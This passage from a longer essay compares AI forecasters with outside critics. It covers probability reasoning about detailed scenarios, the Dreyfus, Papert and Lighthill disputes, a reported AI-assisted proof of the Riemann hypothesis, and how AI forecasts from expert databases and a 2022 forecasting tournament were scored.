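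Forecasters can do better by splitting the problem into smaller predictions, such as next year's test scores, computing costs or the length of software tasks AI can complete, and then checking the results. They still get no feedback on the last step, which is drawing conclusions about AGI from those results.

Critics face the same difficulty when they make their own predictions. Whether firms will take decades to reorganise around AI is a question about human behaviour in changing conditions, and it will be settled only once. A forecast based on a historian's expertise about electricity therefore belongs in the right-hand column, even though the expertise itself comes at least partly from the left.

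### Grind, insight and the Riemann hypothesis

Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish between "grind" and "insight". Grind means applying work and resources to a problem, confident that they will be enough. Its timing is fairly predictable, and project managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take if they aren't directly involved in it. Moore's law is grind on a huge scale, where the efforts of many thousands of engineers average out into a steady curve. Insight requires an idea that nobody has had yet, so its timing is much harder to predict.

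Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. They asked how anyone would predict when it would be solved. If building AGI is that kind of problem, a timeline for it should have very wide error bars.

Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude, released the proof on 20 November 2026 in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written programs had checked the result.

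Hardly anyone had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the combined forecast of users on Metaculus was about 2035 just before the announcement and in the 2040s as recently as July. Some users had probably not updated their forecasts, but Mowshowitz doubts that an up-to-date figure would have been anywhere near 2026. In August Claude had tried to resolve the hypothesis and failed, though Anthropic reported that the attempt had improved a related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was a fair description of the mathematics at the time, but it did not indicate when the problem would be solved.

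Armstrong and colleagues were therefore right that insight is hard to predict. That uncertainty means a new idea could come soon or much later, as the Riemann hypothesis illustrates. People often mistakenly take "this needs a new idea" to mean "this is a long way off".

It is less clear that the proof is an example of insight. Alpöge's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, does describe real ideas. He says he proposed combining two quite different ones and found the right setting for them, and that Claude then made suggestions that left him "in awe". But the proof also involved grind on a scale no human mathematician could attempt. It runs to 17 million lines, which Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved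 the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that their argument took up more than 250,000 pages.

If the same system can supply both ideas and almost unlimited labour, companies may be able to produce insights by using more computing power. Discoveries might then arrive at a steadier rate, as improvements in chips do, and timelines would become more reliable. One success can't establish this, because we would need to know how often such attempts fail. This one also depended on a human's choice of direction and on events nobody could have scheduled. Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind the proof begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, only six weeks before the timeline ends.

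Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. This is plausible when a new training method can be judged by whether it raises a test score, although running the experiment takes much longer than checking a line of Lean. It is less plausible for abilities that we can't measure well. The distinction between grind and insight is still a useful reminder of how uncertain forecasts are, but it no longer supports the assumption that insight must come from a human.

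### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

Some forecasts are written as stories. "AI 2027", for example, describes a possible path to superhuman AI month by month. Details make a story easier to picture and criticise, but each one makes the whole story less probable.

People often judge a claim more probable when it includes more detail. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with discrimination, and said which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

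Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some of them how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group gave a probability about three times as high. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made the break easier to believe, but it could also have happened for other reasons.

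The mistake became much rarer in some of their experiments when they asked how many people out of 100 would fit each description. A reader of an AGI scenario can similarly ask how many of 100 possible futures would contain every event in it.

The arithmetic is harsh. Suppose a scenario has eight steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

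Every step is likely, but the whole sequence has only about a 17 per cent chance.

This calculation is correct only if each step has an 80 per cent chance given that all the earlier ones have happened. People who use it against a forecast often estimate each step separately, which can mislead badly. If AI has already automated most programming, for example, it is more likely to automate AI research. Suppose the first step has an 80 per cent chance and each of the other seven has a 95 per cent chance once the previous ones have happened. The chance of all eight happening is then 0.8 × 0.95⁷, or about 56 per cent.

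In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, assumed a 50 per cent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. Trump won, which does not by itself prove the forecast wrong, but Silver did not account for the fact that surviving the early stages would be evidence that Trump would survive the later ones. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

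An outcome may also be reachable by several routes. If three independent routes to AGI each had a 17 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 43 per cent. The figure would be lower if one event, such as a collapse in investment, could block all three. A low probability for the plot of "AI 2027" therefore does not imply a low probability for AGI, and a critic who refutes one step in that plot has not ruled out other routes.

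### When "if" turns into "when"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects to a different way of making a possibility seem likely, which is to start treating it as a fact halfway through a sentence. In *If and Then* (2007), which is mainly about nanotechnology and human enhancement, he notes that many discussions begin with something that might become possible and move straight to a consequence that supposedly demands attention now. One of his examples concerns AI: if machines come to act more and more independently, we need to change the criminal law to hold them responsible.

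Nordmann's clearest example is about ageing. It is reasonable to say that if we could ever make people immortal, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Nordmann thinks this argument tends to slide into the unreasonable conclusion that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, and he calls this "foreshortening the conditional". He contrasts it with the debate about global warming, in which people first became convinced that the trend was real and then asked what to do. He also thinks that ethical concern is scarce, so concern about remote technologies takes attention away from present ones.

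Nordmann makes the same charge against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI made "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann thought Bostrom was treating uncertainty as if it made both outcomes equally probable. He is right that being unable to rule something out doesn't justify any particular probability. But he also called the prospect "incredible", and that judgement looks weaker now. Chen and colleagues believe that human-level AI already exists, and many people who disagree with them would still hesitate to assume it won't exist in 2050.

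Another of Nordmann's examples came from the draft minutes of a workshop, which noted that brain implants had progressed from transmitting 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later, and suggested that at a similar rate they might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann thought there was no real trend to extend. The implants missed that date, but in 2023 two research groups in California reported implants that turned paralysed people's attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. Extending the curve was careless, but it gave a better idea of what was coming than dismissing it would have.

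In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that confining ethics to likely developments would leave science without guidance and exclude some of our most important ethical projects. She considers the issue of speculation a distraction from what matters, the value at stake. Even a very unlikely outcome can be worth preparing for if it would be bad enough. A 1 per cent chance of a million deaths, for example, means 10,000 expected deaths, twice as many as a 50 per cent chance of 10,000.

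Roache's argument is a good answer to the complaint about wasted attention, because even a small chance may deserve attention. It doesn't answer the complaint about credibility, because deserving attention doesn't make an outcome more likely. Her calculation needs a probability, and somebody can make almost any fantasy seem urgent by combining an invented probability with an enormous loss.

Other philosophers have tried to say when speculation is legitimate. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* finds unrealistic examples easier to justify in basic moral theory than in applied ethics, where they can distract from urgent problems. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* defends speculative work if scholars are clear about its purpose and don't treat a technology as inevitable. The second condition is more useful for AGI. A forecaster can describe a world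 with AGI to find out what might go wrong, as long as nobody later cites the description as evidence that such a world is coming.

### One forecast and one denial

Shane Legg's estimate of a 50 per cent chance of minimal AGI by 2028 is a good forecast for testing these criteria. A good sceptical claim to test is Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, in *AGI is not a milestone*, that reaching AGI would not bring sudden economic change.

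| | Legg | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Timeline | Metastatement about AGI, containing a scenario |
| Method | Trends in computing, plus expert judgement | The outside view, plus a causal account of delays |
| A version that could fail | By the end of 2028, an AI system can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do | In the five years after a system passes an agreed test for AGI, rich economies grow no faster than they did in the post-war boom |
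| Main hidden premise | More computing and effort will supply the abilities still missing | AI cannot itself do much of the work of reorganising firms |
| If history had gone differently | Computing would probably still have grown, but perhaps not spending on AI | Electricity might have spread faster in a country without old factories to convert |
| Under another author's name | Loses most of its force | Loses little |
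| When the answer comes | Within about two years | Years after AGI, if AGI arrives |

Legg's forecast is mostly clear, but "by 2028" could mean the beginning or the end of that year, and somebody would have to decide which tasks count. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten components would be one possible, though demanding, test. Even then, no single result could refute a forecast of 50 per cent. It could only favour one forecaster over another. If a sceptic gave a 5 per cent chance, the result would favour Legg by a factor of ten if minimal AGI arrived on time (0.5 ÷ 0.05), and the sceptic by a factor of about two if it didn't (0.95 ÷ 0.5).

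The forecast does worse when we imagine that someone else made it. A bare probability contains no argument, so a reader who doesn't know Legg has little reason to accept it. His reputation counts for something, and he had settled on roughly this date by about 2011, long before it was fashionable. But he works for a company that is trying to build AGI, and even a long career in AI doesn't give anyone practice at predicting when AGI will arrive.

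Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons that a reader can check. The weakness in their argument is that "sudden" has no agreed meaning, so the table has to use a definition that they might reject. They are also computer scientists writing about economic history, so by Armstrong and colleagues' standard they deserve no more benefit of the doubt on that subject than a historian would on neural networks.

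Rapid change requires firms to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise quickly, and a delay in any one of these is enough to slow it. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance of going quickly, all three would do so only about 12 per cent of the time. This calculation favours those who expect slow change, but the three are not independent. An AI system that could design the products might also train the staff and plan the reorganisation, so the delays could shrink together.

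The two claims are compatible when written out in this form. Legg could be right about what a system will be able to do in 2028 even if, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, most offices look much the same in 2033. A real disagreement would have to be about whether a system that meets Legg's definition could remove the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. An AI researcher could test part of this question by having such a system do a firm's planning, but would need someone who understands firms to judge the result.

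## Historical disputes between AI researchers and outside critics

Nobody can score Legg's forecast yet, but AI researchers have been making predictions with specific dates since the 1950s, and outsiders have been disputing them for nearly as long. Some of those disputes are old enough that we can now see who was right about what.

### One summer, then ten years

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave the field its name in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College working on machines that could use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these by the end of the summer. They thought the computers of the day might be too small to imitate the brain's higher functions, but that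 the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

Claude Shannon, Nathaniel Rochester, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy were highly qualified to make predictions about AI. Shannon had founded information theory, Rochester had designed IBM's 701 computer, Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve cells, and McCarthy studied the mathematics of thought. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that their confidence came from experience, since they had often solved hard problems by building a simple model and improving it until it worked. Computers could also do calculations that only very able people could manage, so ordinary English didn't seem like the harder task, but it turned out to be much harder. Researchers now use the term Moravec's paradox for the finding that tasks people find easy are often hard for computers, and vice versa.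 The 701 had only 73,728 bits of memory, about 9 kilobytes, so anyone who expected such a machine to think had to assume that most of what a brain does is unnecessary.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell went further and gave dates. With J. C. Shaw, they had written a program that found proofs in logic. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length a 1957 lecture in which Simon told operations researchers that machines could already think, learn and create. He said that in "a visible future" they would handle every kind of problem that the human mind had tackled. His evidence included a program that played a fair game of draughts, another that designed small electric motors, and a computer in Illinois that composed music. He warned that successful examples were "still very few", but made four predictions for the next ten years.

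| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Arguably in 1996, when a program settled the Robbins conjecture in algebra; beyond serious doubt by 2026 |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date, because it depends on the critics |
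| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about them | Not yet, though many psychologists now describe the mind as processing information |

None of the four predictions came true on time, except perhaps the one about music, if a very generous critic accepted the Illinois piece. Simon didn't think he had failed. In emails about the chess prediction the year after Deep Blue's victory, he called the set "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would repeat it for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998). He had a point about the direction of progress. One of his examples of a problem beyond the computers of 1957 was drafting a company's sick-leave policy, which a chatbot can now do in seconds. But he had said "within ten years", and the chess prediction came true thirty years after that deadline.

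Some people doubted the dates at once, and not all of them were outsiders. The mathematician Richard Bellman worked at the RAND Corporation, the American research organisation where Newell and Simon had done much of their work. In *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, Bellman (1958) sarcastically offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism", which was "Never make negative predictions." Simon and Newell's *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958) summarised his complaint as saying they were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Bellman's joke has a serious point, because a prediction that machines will do something can come true late and still impress people, whereas a single success refutes a prediction that they never will.

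Knowledge of chess also helped people judge the prediction. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who recalled seeing the articles on RAND's chess program and laughing at the prediction "because I knew too much about chess". People's memories of having been right are not very reliable, but a strong chess player was well placed to see how far that program was from a champion.

### A philosopher at RAND

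The best-known outside critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate the AI programme that Newell and Simon led. Paul Armer of RAND thought he was hiring an impartial critic. Armer held back the paper Dreyfus produced, according to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, but then decided that disliking its conclusion did not justify withholding it.

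Dreyfus (1965) began *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* by reviewing AI's record. In game playing, problem solving and translation, he found that a quick early success was followed by large claims and then very little progress. Work on pattern recognition had no easy early successes and soon stalled as well. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and one of its leading researchers now called the outlook "grim". Another researcher had predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this had not happened. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost its last official game, in 1960, to a ten-year-old novice.

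Dreyfus thought these failures had a common cause. Programs worked through explicit possibilities one after another, which he argued people mostly do not do. One of his examples was a chess player whom Simon had asked to think aloud. The player first noticed that a rook was undefended, and only then worked out moves and replies. Dreyfus asked how the player had noticed the rook. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that people consider fewer than 100 positions when choosing a move, so the player could hardly have checked everything on the board first. Dreyfus concluded that information at the edge of our awareness guides our attention without our considering it item by item.

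Dreyfus also thought people could tell what was essential to a problem, and he pointed out that his opponents had supplied this ability themselves. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program that planned its way through logic problems by ignoring minor changes. They had sorted its twelve operations by hand into eight essential and four inessential before it ran. Dreyfus thought this sorting was the part that needed insight.

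His third example was the human tolerance of ambiguity, which he borrowed from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a specialist in machine translation. Bar-Hillel had imagined a story about a child finding his toy box that included the sentence "The box was in the pen." Any reader knows that this pen is a playpen, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel said that no existing or imaginable program could work this out, and that giving a computer an encyclopaedia would be hopeless because people know too many facts to list.

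Dreyfus drew on these arguments to classify tasks by whether digital computers could do them, which gave others predictions to test. He expected computers to do well at rote association and simple formal tasks, including draughts, but to make only limited progress at chess, go and difficult mathematics. He expected them to fail completely at riddles, at translating natural language and at recognising varied or distorted patterns. He thought significant progress on the harder tasks would require "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known example.

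He was less consistent about how sure he was. At one point he wrote that only experiments could show how far faster machines and cleverer programs would get, and that the limit "may be near". Twenty pages later he wrote that it was near and that optimism bordered on self-delusion.

### Papert's reply and a game of chess

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert responded furiously to Dreyfus. Papert was a mathematician and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Dreyfus taught philosophy. He objected to Dreyfus's arguments and to the praise they were getting. He said he had no interest in whether the conclusions were true, since his "maiden Aunt Agatha" held the same ones.

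Some of his corrections are devastating. Dreyfus had written that a draughts program could explore every possibility as many as twenty moves ahead, and he used this to explain why computers could manage draughts but not chess. Papert put the average number of legal moves in draughts at about seven. Looking twenty moves ahead therefore means examining this many sequences:

7²⁰ ≈ 80,000,000,000,000,000

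A computer examining a million sequences a second would need about 2,500 years to choose a single move. Dreyfus also wrote as if a computer had to search a long list from one end to the other. Papert compared this to reading a whole telephone directory to find one number.

Papert's more general complaint was that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. A program that failed on a 1950s machine might succeed on one with a thousand or a million times the capacity. Papert thought that most of AI's difficulties came from shortages of money, talent and theory, which Dreyfus had mistaken for absolute limits.

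Papert also defended Simon, whom Dreyfus had accused of hiding the weakness of his chess program in a 1962 article. According to Papert, the article described rules for human players to follow. Four months later, Newell, Shaw and Simon called the existing chess programs "mediocre" in print, and Dreyfus quoted that admission elsewhere in his paper.

The most famous episode in the quarrel was a chess game. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with his sentence beneath it. Dreyfus correctly protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction, but he had used that fact as evidence that AI was near its limit. Papert asked whether Dreyfus now considered Greenblatt's program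 a significant advance. If he did, his method had misled him, and if he didn't, because the program couldn't beat the champion, then his limit no longer ruled out much that ordinary people can do.

A computer's win over the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in one game of chess was little evidence about the rest of AI. Simon had expected a computer to be world champion by the year Dreyfus lost.

### Why the outsider did better

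Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Dreyfus was much closer to the truth than the AI researchers he criticized. He foresaw that their optimism would fade and that ambiguity, context and unconscious recognition would cause difficulties. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a careful reader in 1965 would have backed the researchers, because they had built the machines, while Dreyfus had no training in AI and contradicted nearly everyone who had. They credit him with knowing the field's work well, whereas Papert thought he barely understood its language.

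Dreyfus and Papert can both be partly right. Dreyfus had what Collins calls primary source knowledge, and Papert shows how poorly it served him on technical details. According to Papert, most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from one anthology of early papers, so he was also out of date. But his forecast depended mainly on comparing what researchers had promised with what they had delivered, and on knowing a good deal about how people use language, neither of which required him to understand technical details such as how to search a list.

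Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, and to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. Armstrong and colleagues quote the historian Daniel Crevier, who thought that researchers might have acted on some of Dreyfus's criticisms much earlier if he had made them less aggressively. This is plausible, although we can't test it. Papert's anger certainly shaped what he chose to answer. In his preface, he mentions the real difficulties of translating Russian by computer only as something people had said to him in Dreyfus's defence, but he later spends many pages on draughts.

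### Rules, learning and digital computers

Armstrong and colleagues reached their verdict in 2014, when they could still write that nobody had completed the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal. Since then, AI systems have learned to translate, write, solve riddles and recognise faces, and no human can beat the best of them at go. They can also easily handle Bar-Hillel's toy box example. All of these systems run on digital computers, so Dreyfus was wrong about what such machines could do.

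Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of his own time. Nobody managed to write down the rules for translating a novel or recognising a friend. The systems that succeeded learned from examples, and a trained network weighs together a vast number of faint cues that no programmer listed. In 1965 Dreyfus had described people learning such skills in a similar way, from examples and without explicit rules, but he didn't foresee that machines might do so too. He thought that learning a language already required the human abilities that computers lacked, so proposing that computers learn it wouldn't solve the problem.

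In the journal *Daedalus*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus later distinguished two schools of AI, one that manipulated symbols by logic and one that simulated neurons and used statistics. Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 arguments are much stronger against the first school, even though his conclusion applied to all digital computers.

One step in Dreyfus's 1965 paper accounts for much of the difference. He conceded that a digital computer could in principle imitate any physical system, including a brain, by solving the equations that describe it. He dismissed the possibility because nobody knew the equations and the calculation would take too long. Modern neural networks digitally imitate something that works quite unlike a list of rules, though they don't solve the brain's equations. They became good only when researchers could afford enormous amounts of computing. The Dartmouth group had treated computing capacity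 as a secondary problem, and Dreyfus had hardly considered it. Papert showed the most foresight on this question, but he dismissed people as romantics for hoping that intelligence would emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines, which is a fair description of a neural network before and during training.

In 1965, Dreyfus asked what a digital computer could be programmed to do, and he set aside whether robots could be conscious or fall in love. His defenders can still say that these systems don't understand what they translate, and they may be right, but that is a different claim from the one he made.

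### Lighthill's two months

Sir James Lighthill had much more influence over AI research than Dreyfus did. The head of the Science Research Council, Britain's main funder of university science, asked Lighthill, a famous expert on the movement of fluids, to help it decide which AI projects to support. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill promised only to describe how the field "appears to a lay person after two months" of reading and of talking and writing to researchers, whereas Collins spent decades among physicists before he could pass for one.

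Lighthill divided AI into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and a middle category, mainly building robots, that was supposed to connect the two. He saw value in automation and brain research but very little in the middle category. His main technical reason was the "combinatorial explosion", the multiplication of possibilities that makes it hopeless to search twenty moves ahead in draughts. He argued that methods that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones. He also compared old promises with results, as Dreyfus had, and was rightly suspicious when respected scientists told him to expect an all-purpose machine intelligence in the 1980s and machines cleverer than people by 2000.

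The council published Lighthill's survey in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) with responses, including comments by the psychologist Stuart Sutherland and by Donald Michie, whose group at Edinburgh was building a robot called Freddy and so had the most to lose. McCarthy, writing from California, noted in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many authors but not one specific paper, which made his judgements hard to check. McCarthy's deeper objection was that Lighthill's three categories left out what he considered the field's main business, the study of problem solving in its own right, separate from both its applications and the brain. McCarthy already knew about the combinatorial explosion. He and his colleagues had written in the Dartmouth proposal that trying every possible answer was inefficient and that AI needed a theory of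 how to avoid it.

The BBC then filmed Lighthill at the Royal Institution in London, debating Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory over whether the general-purpose robot was a mirage. Artibrains' *Lighthill Report (1973)* points to recordings of the debate, which are still online. Michie and McCarthy's own record gives some reason to doubt AI researchers' forecasts. In 1968 they bet the chess master David Levy that a computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and Levy won the bet in 1978.

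According to Artibrains, the British government drastically cut AI funding as a direct result of the Lighthill report, which contributed to the first "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest. Funding did fall, but it is harder to establish how much of the fall the report caused. The Science Research Council had asked for the report because it was already deciding what to support, and it had other reasons for doubt from work on machine translation and chess.

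Lighthill was right about AI's near future, but he misjudged the field. He was least convinced by the idea that general methods could be worth studying even if they belonged to neither engineering nor brain science, which is close to how today's AI came about. In places he was hardly more tactful than Dreyfus. He suggested, not entirely seriously, that men might build robots to make up for being unable to bear children. His tone did him little harm because he was writing for the people who awarded the grants, while Dreyfus was insulting the researchers who would have had to change their work.

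### The critics nobody remembers

Dreyfus and Lighthill are weak evidence that outsiders are good at spotting AI researchers' mistakes, because we know about these two only because they were interesting. Dreyfus was right when the experts were wrong, and then made mistakes that people enjoyed pointing out. Lighthill affected budgets. Hardly anybody has gone back to count the philosophers, columnists and physicists of the 1960s who made unremarkable mistakes about computers.

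Judging outside critics by the ones we remember can be misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 outsiders published doubts about AI in that decade and 10 turned out to be right. If we remember 8 of those 10 and the 5 most spectacular failures among the rest, then about 62 per cent of the critics we remember were right, compared with 10 per cent of all 100. Armstrong and colleagues, who admire Dreyfus, also warn that most predictions by outsiders are wrong.

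People also tend to remember AI researchers' failed predictions more than their accurate ones. Histories of AI often mention Simon's missed deadlines, but a researcher who said in 1957 that computers would take forty years to master chess would have made a much better forecast and probably wouldn't be famous for it.

The verdict also depends on when it is made. Dreyfus looked foolish at the chessboard in 1967 and perceptive in 2014, and by 2026 he seemed right about rules but wrong about computers. Critics who look foolish today may have to wait just as long to be reassessed, as may forecasters. A fairer comparison would need many predictions from both groups, recorded before anyone knew which would be worth remembering.

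## Forecasts scored against what happened

The closest thing to such a collection in 2012 was a database of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled from the literature for the Singularity Institute, an American group concerned with the future of advanced AI. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) took the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI and compared the experts' dates with those of journalists, writers and amateurs. It reported that the two groups predicted alike, which would be a strong reason not to defer to AI researchers about timelines, but it had compared the wrong groups.

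### Ninety-five dates and one wrong column

Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if someone gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he took that year. He and Sotala then calculated how many years ahead each prediction looked. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the 62 predictions they counted as expert (34 per cent) and 13 of the 33 they counted as non-expert (39 per cent). The 15 predictions that had already failed were distributed in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that experts added anything to estimates of when AI would arrive.

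They also found little support for the popular joke that AI researchers always expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Four years later Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. It had eight columns recording how people had arrived at their predictions, one of them labelled "expert authority" (Grace 2016, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*). That label covered experts who gave no reasons beyond their own judgement, and also non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. A journalist who repeated researchers' opinions therefore counted as an expert, while an AI researcher who argued from a model did not. Exactly 62 predictions had the label. Sotala agreed that it must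 have been mistaken for a record of who was an expert.

Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were counted as both experts and non-experts, so some agreement between the two groups is not surprising.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by who had made them:

| Who made the prediction | Share expecting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share expecting it in more than 75 years |
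|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse". The percentages fit groups of only 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions. If so, the half of "others" that expected a very long wait amounts to four predictions.

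People who work on AGI may expect it soon because they know more about it, or they may have chosen the work because they already did. The futurists, most of whom don't build AI, gave dates much closer to the AGI researchers' than other AI researchers did, which suggests that technical knowledge was not the main cause of the optimism. The table can't show which group was more accurate because most of the dates had not arrived, so testing accuracy requires questions that can be answered sooner.

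### A tournament with 38 answers

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Participants worked through four stages, with incentives for accuracy and for writing reasons that improved other people's forecasts. The 172 questions concerned AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 38 had answers by mid-2025.

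Language models had improved much faster than either group expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had put on the results that actually occurred:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
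| The score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Forecasters often grade probabilities like these with the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the score is:

(probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. Anyone can score 0.25 by always answering 50 per cent. (Brier's original version gives numbers twice as large.) AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the scores on that question are:

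Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

Domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

Both scores are very poor. If no AI system had reached the standard, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007, and both would have looked excellent. By choosing the lower probability, the superforecasters could beat the experts' score by less than 0.01 or do worse by about 0.12. That was a good choice only if the true chance of a gold was below about 5.5 per cent.

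The Brier score is popular because it rewards people for saying what they believe. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 10 per cent chance and says so, her expected score is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. If she says 0 per cent to sound decisive, her expected score worsens to 0.10, and if she says 30 per cent to sound cautious, it worsens to 0.13.

One bad score doesn't prove that a forecaster was careless, since events with a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about one time in 43. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to excuse, but the same rapid improvement in language models caused all of them, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

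Across all 38 questions, the domain experts' advantage disappears. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily explain. Superforecasters were more accurate than domain experts on some of the climate technology questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and domain experts 0.60 million.

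In both fields, the specialists expected more progress than the generalists did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the generalists' in AI but less accurate in climate technology. AI experts may have understood language models better than superforecasters did, or people may tend to be optimistic about their own field, and optimism happened to be more accurate in AI. Two climate questions are too few to decide between these explanations.

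Educated members of the public did far worse than superforecasters and domain experts. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is about the level of the third-worst person in a hundred.

Individual participants failed to beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did no better than extending the trend.

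This should worry critics as well as forecasters, because a person who responds to every prediction with "nothing much will happen" will seem right on most questions but miss the few that matter most.

Superforecasters and domain experts disagree strongly about the risk of human extinction, and their scores can't be used to decide which group to believe, although many people hoped they could. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and a later study examined other possible sources of the disagreement. More questions will be resolved in 2030. One depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a non-technical thinker, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and domain experts 9 per cent.

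### A year forecast by people who expected AGI soon

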